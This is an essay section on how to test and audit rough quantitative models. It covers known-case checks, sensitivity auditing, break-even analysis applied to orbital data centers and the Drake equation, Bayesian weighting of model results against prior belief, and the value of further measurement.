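A reader can test a model on a known case before trusting it on an unknown one. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) retells how a model put AIDS deaths in South Africa at 250,000 for 1999. Only 375,000 people died there that year of all causes, so AIDS would have caused two thirds of all deaths. Two other models gave 143,000 and 92,000. The comparison with total deaths made the first estimate suspect, but it didn't show that the epidemic was small, since even the lowest estimate was about a quarter of all deaths.

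For the Drake equation, the only known case is humanity. Baak and Snoek point out that some published estimates of N are many orders of magnitude below one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe. By their figures, even an estimate at that level would imply a chance of only about one in 300 billion that the observable universe contains any civilization now. They therefore reject such models, though people who think our own existence carries no information would not.

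If a model fails on a known case, something in it is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which part. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whom Saltelli and his co-authors quote in both papers, notes that the fault could lie in the laws, the data or the basic conception. Passing is also weak evidence if the model has enough adjustable numbers to fit any short record, as with the two curves that titotal fitted to METR's data.

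Testing different values won't reveal a mistake in a model's structure, meaning the inputs it includes and how it combines them. The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, contained 286 smaller models. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the modelers assumed that water seeps down through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimeter a year. Scientists then found chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a speed of around three meters a year, or 3,000 times the top of the range. The modelers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through cracks. Varying all the inputs together within their original ranges would not have revealed this.

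The Shuttle's fixed annual costs suggest testing how the result changes if Starship has them too. Forethought's launch formula leaves them out, so a Starship that flies ten times costs $93 per kilogram whether those flights take a month or a decade. If SpaceX had fixed costs of $1 billion a year, they would add $7 per kilogram at 1,000 flights a year, and orbit would still be 5% cheaper than the ground. At 25 flights a year, they would add $267 per kilogram, and orbit would be 29% more expensive.

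Turyshev shows how adding one term can change a result. He multiplies the cost of delivered computing by a penalty for satellites that fail before the end of their planned life:

penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the chance of failure per year and T is the planned life. With λ at 10% and a planned life of five years, the penalty is 1.27. He then raises λ to 0.3 to account for chips on the ground improving by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same. This increases the penalty by about half, to 1.93, which would reverse any narrow advantage for orbit. But an operator on the ground who keeps the same chips for five years also falls behind, so the full increase applies only if the ground data center always has the newest hardware.

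### Auditing the assumptions

The economist Edward Leamer proposed that modelers try a large set of alternative assumptions and report the full range of conclusions that follow. In a passage that Saltelli and colleagues quote, he trusts the conclusions only if the assumptions are "wide enough to be credible" and the conclusions "narrow enough to be useful". Many models can meet one condition by failing the other. For example, Westby and Conselice's range of 4 to 211 civilizations is narrow enough to be useful, but only because they fixed the chances of life and intelligence at 1.

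Saltelli and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis into sensitivity auditing, which has seven rules for models that influence policy. Under these rules, auditors look for hidden assumptions, artificially reduced uncertainty, and precise answers to the wrong question. Saltelli and colleagues also recommend involving people from other fields and people the decision will affect.

One audit examined a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukemia a year, out of about 110. Reviewers found 35 assumptions, many of them unstated in the original report. They ranked the assumptions by likely effect on the answer, then scored the evidence for each. The assumptions with the largest effects also tended to have the weakest support. The most important was that power lines cause leukemia at all, but the studies had shown only an association. The calculation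 contained no number for doubt about causation, so a simulation that varied all its numbers would have missed it.

Auditors can apply the same two scores to any back-of-envelope model, and they should focus on assumptions that have a large effect and weak evidence. In Forethought's model, they should check the cost of reusing Starship before the strength of sunlight, though both affect the result.

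Audits can be misused as well. Tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking for decades. Anyone who wants to block a project can likewise widen its ranges until no conclusion is possible, so critics need evidence for their inputs just as modelers do. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want auditors to check for inflated uncertainty as well as hidden uncertainty.

### Break-even analysis

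When one input is much less certain than the rest, a modeler can use break-even analysis instead of guessing it. The modeler writes a formula for the cost of each of two options, sets the formulas equal and solves for the uncertain input. The reader then only has to judge whether the true value is above or below the break-even point.

Turyshev describes his limits on launch and building costs as "benchmark thresholds rather than forecasts". He uses the same method to decide whether an operator should build its own ground stations or pay a relay company for each gigabyte. In his example, ground stations cost $10,000 per kilowatt of computing, equivalent to $1,000 a year. The computers run 80% of the time and exchange 15 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour they use:

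$1,000 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.8 × 15 gigabytes) = $0.0095 per gigabyte

An operator offered relay service at 2 cents per gigabyte should build the stations, and one offered it at half a cent should buy the service. This ignores the cost of fitting relay terminals to the satellites. If the quote is for a long contract, neither operator needs to forecast relay prices over the next decade.

The method can also settle disputes. One person may expect launches to cost $20 per kilogram and another $90, but both figures are below Forethought's break-even cost of about $137, so the two can reach the same verdict without agreeing on the forecast.

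A break-even value is only as reliable as the other inputs. When two inputs are unknown, the modeler has to give pairs of break-even values. For example, if infrastructure on the ground costs $20,000 per kilowatt, building and launching a satellite can cost at most $1,000 per kilogram to break even if it weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, $500 at 40, or $250 at 80.

The threshold also helps little if it falls in the middle of the range people already think possible. Suppose a reader considers every launch cost between $13 and $1,500 per kilogram equally likely on a log scale. The chance that the true cost is below $137 is then 50%, so the reader knows what to watch for but still can't say which option will win. A threshold of $1,000 would have been much more useful, because the same reader would see a 91% chance that the true cost is below it.

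### How unlikely technology must be for humans to be alone

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, applied break-even analysis to the Drake equation. They asked whether any other technological species has ever existed, even if it died out long ago, so they could drop the factor for longevity. They then combined the factors for life, intelligence and technology into one unknown, the probability *f* that a planet in the habitable zone ever produces a technological species:

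A = number of planets in habitable zones × *f*

A is the average number of such species over the whole of history. Our galaxy has about 60 billion suitable planets, so A is 1 when *f* is one in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10^−11. For the observable universe, they multiplied 2 × 10^22 stars by 0.2 planets each to get 4 × 10^21 planets. They also set a stricter standard, an A of 0.01, which means that only one rerun of history in a hundred would produce even one technological species:

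0.01 ÷ (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^−24

This value is called the "pessimism line". It can't be compared directly with the figure for the galaxy, because the two use different values of A. With an A of 1, the threshold for the universe would be 2.5 × 10^−22.

The calculation is more informative because it uses numbers that astronomers have measured and leaves *f* unknown instead of estimating it from three guesses. If humans are the only technological species in cosmic history, the odds of one arising on each suitable planet must be extraordinarily low, and the calculation shows how low, which nobody could do before surveys of planets. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) had already used the method for another purpose. It found that a probability of one in a million billion per planet would still produce at least 1,000 technological species within our region of the universe.

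The main objection to Frank and Sullivan's threshold is that it doesn't show whether the true probability is above or below it. Nothing rules out a probability as small as 10^−24. If life required one particular chain of 83 RNA units to form by chance, the relevant probability would be nearer 10^−50. Under Sandberg and colleagues' ranges, the chance that *f* is below the pessimism line is about 34%, or 17% with the narrower spread that Lumina used. Someone can therefore accept the threshold and still have considerable doubt about whether anyone else has ever existed.

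Frank and Sullivan also overstate what follows if *f* is above the line. If *f* is only just above it, humanity would almost certainly be the only case, although they write that it would not be. The table extends Baak and Snoek's method, which counts humanity as one known case, to several values of *f*.

| Probability per suitable planet | Average number of species, A | Chance of at least one besides humans |
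|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^−24 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 2.5 × 10^−22 | 1 | 42% |
| 1.1 × 10^−21 | 4.5 | 95% |

Changing *f* by less than three orders of magnitude changes the answer from "almost certainly alone" to "almost certainly not alone". The uncertainty in *f* is much larger, spanning dozens of orders of magnitude.

Baak and Snoek treat the pessimism line as a lower limit on *f* with 99% confidence. They reason that if *f* were below the line, there would be less than a 1% chance of any technological species existing anywhere, yet one does. This makes the line evidence about the actual value of *f* only for readers who accept their disputed view of what our existence shows.

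### Weighing a model against prior belief

People usually have an opinion before they see a model's result, so they need a way to combine the two. Holden Karnofsky proposed one in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, kept encountering calculations in which multiplying a few rough guesses gave an enormous estimated benefit.

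One website that ranks beers treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The more reviews a beer has, the closer its score gets to the average of its own reviews.

For rough estimates, the equivalent is to average the prior belief and the model's result, weighting each by one divided by its variance. Suppose a model estimates that a project is 100 times as good as a typical one. The reader's prior is centered on 1, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and the model's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. On a log scale, the prior is at 0 and the model's result is at 2:

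(0 ÷ 0.5² + 2 ÷ 1²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.5² + 1 ÷ 1²) = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, the reader should now think the project is about 2.5 times as good as a typical one, not 100 times. The reader's 90% range was 0.15 to 6.6 and becomes 0.46 to 14. The model was informative, but only slightly. A more precise model with the same result would deserve more weight:

| Standard deviation of the model's error, orders of magnitude | Belief after a result of 100 | New 90% range, either way |
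|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | Factor of 6.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | Factor of 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Factor of 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 30 | Factor of 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 84 | Factor of 1.5 |

Even people who trust a modeler's honesty have reason to make this adjustment. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that choosing the option with the best estimate usually leads to disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option tends to be one that was overestimated. If an investor compares ten equally good projects using estimates that are typically off by a factor of two, the best-looking project will typically appear almost three times as good as it is.

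Several people objected to Karnofsky's method in the discussion below his post. The philosopher Toby Ord accepted the principle but doubted that beliefs about such things follow a bell curve, even on a log scale. The shape of the curve matters most for extreme claims. Suppose the reader also thought there was a 1% chance that the project was 100 times as good as a typical one. The model's result would raise that chance to about 5%, and the mean estimate would rise from 4.3 to 9.3 times typical.

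David Barry, another commenter, showed how much the result depends on the prior's spread. He took a published estimate that certain charities could save a life for $100 and assumed that this figure was among the best 5%. If costs among the middle 95% of those charities span four orders of magnitude, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one, it does so for $260. A modeler can therefore tune the prior like any other input. Karnofsky admitted that people can dispute which reference class to use, and that trusting intuition can be an excuse for believing what they want.

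The formula also treats the prior and the model as independent evidence. If modelers have already lowered their inputs because the first result looked too good, readers who then apply their own skepticism may count the same doubt twice. And the formula always gives an estimate between the prior and the model, even when the gap between them suggests a mistake. In the table's last row, they are nearly four standard deviations apart. If both were sound, a gap that large would occur in about one in 11,000 cases, so the reader should look for a mistake instead of accepting 84.

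Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, thought it was more useful for showing that a rough estimate is misleading than for replacing it with a precise one. That seems the right use for infrastructure as well. The exact adjustment depends on a prior that nobody can measure, but the table shows that a claim of 100 from a model accurate to within a factor of ten should change a skeptic's mind only a little. A strong prior can also be wrong. People who relied on one in 2010 would have ignored anyone who expected the cost of solar power to fall by 15% a year.

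### Choosing what to measure next

Better measurements narrow the model's error and make arguments about the prior less important. Saltelli and colleagues describe ranking inputs by how much of the output's uncertainty each one causes, so that researchers can collect data on the most important inputs first. In the example of the satellite's mass and launch price, researchers would start with the price.

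A person making a decision should also ask whether the measurement could change it. Suppose a company will build one gigawatt of computing and wants the lowest average cost. Based on Forethought's figures, building on the ground would cost $36.8 billion. Building in orbit would cost $32.6 billion if a Starship launch costs $51 per kilogram, or $41.2 billion if it costs $228. If the two launch prices are equally likely, orbit costs $36.9 billion on average, so the company chooses the ground.

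If the company could learn the launch cost first, it would choose orbit half the time and pay an average of

0.5 × $32.6 billion + 0.5 × $36.8 billion = $34.7 billion

The information would save it $2.1 billion on average, so it should pay no more than that. Learning only the cost of the radiators, which is about $0.7 billion of the total but could be 50% higher or lower, would be worth about $0.1 billion.

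An input can cause a lot of uncertainty and still not be worth measuring. If the launch cost were certain to be either $1,000 or $1,500 per kilogram, the cost of building in orbit would vary by $24 billion, but the company would build on the ground either way, so learning the figure would save it nothing.

Some measurements also come too late or cost too much. SpaceX can learn how many flights a Starship upper stage survives only by flying one repeatedly. A company that waits for the result loses what the computing would have earned in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if that loss is less than $2.1 billion.
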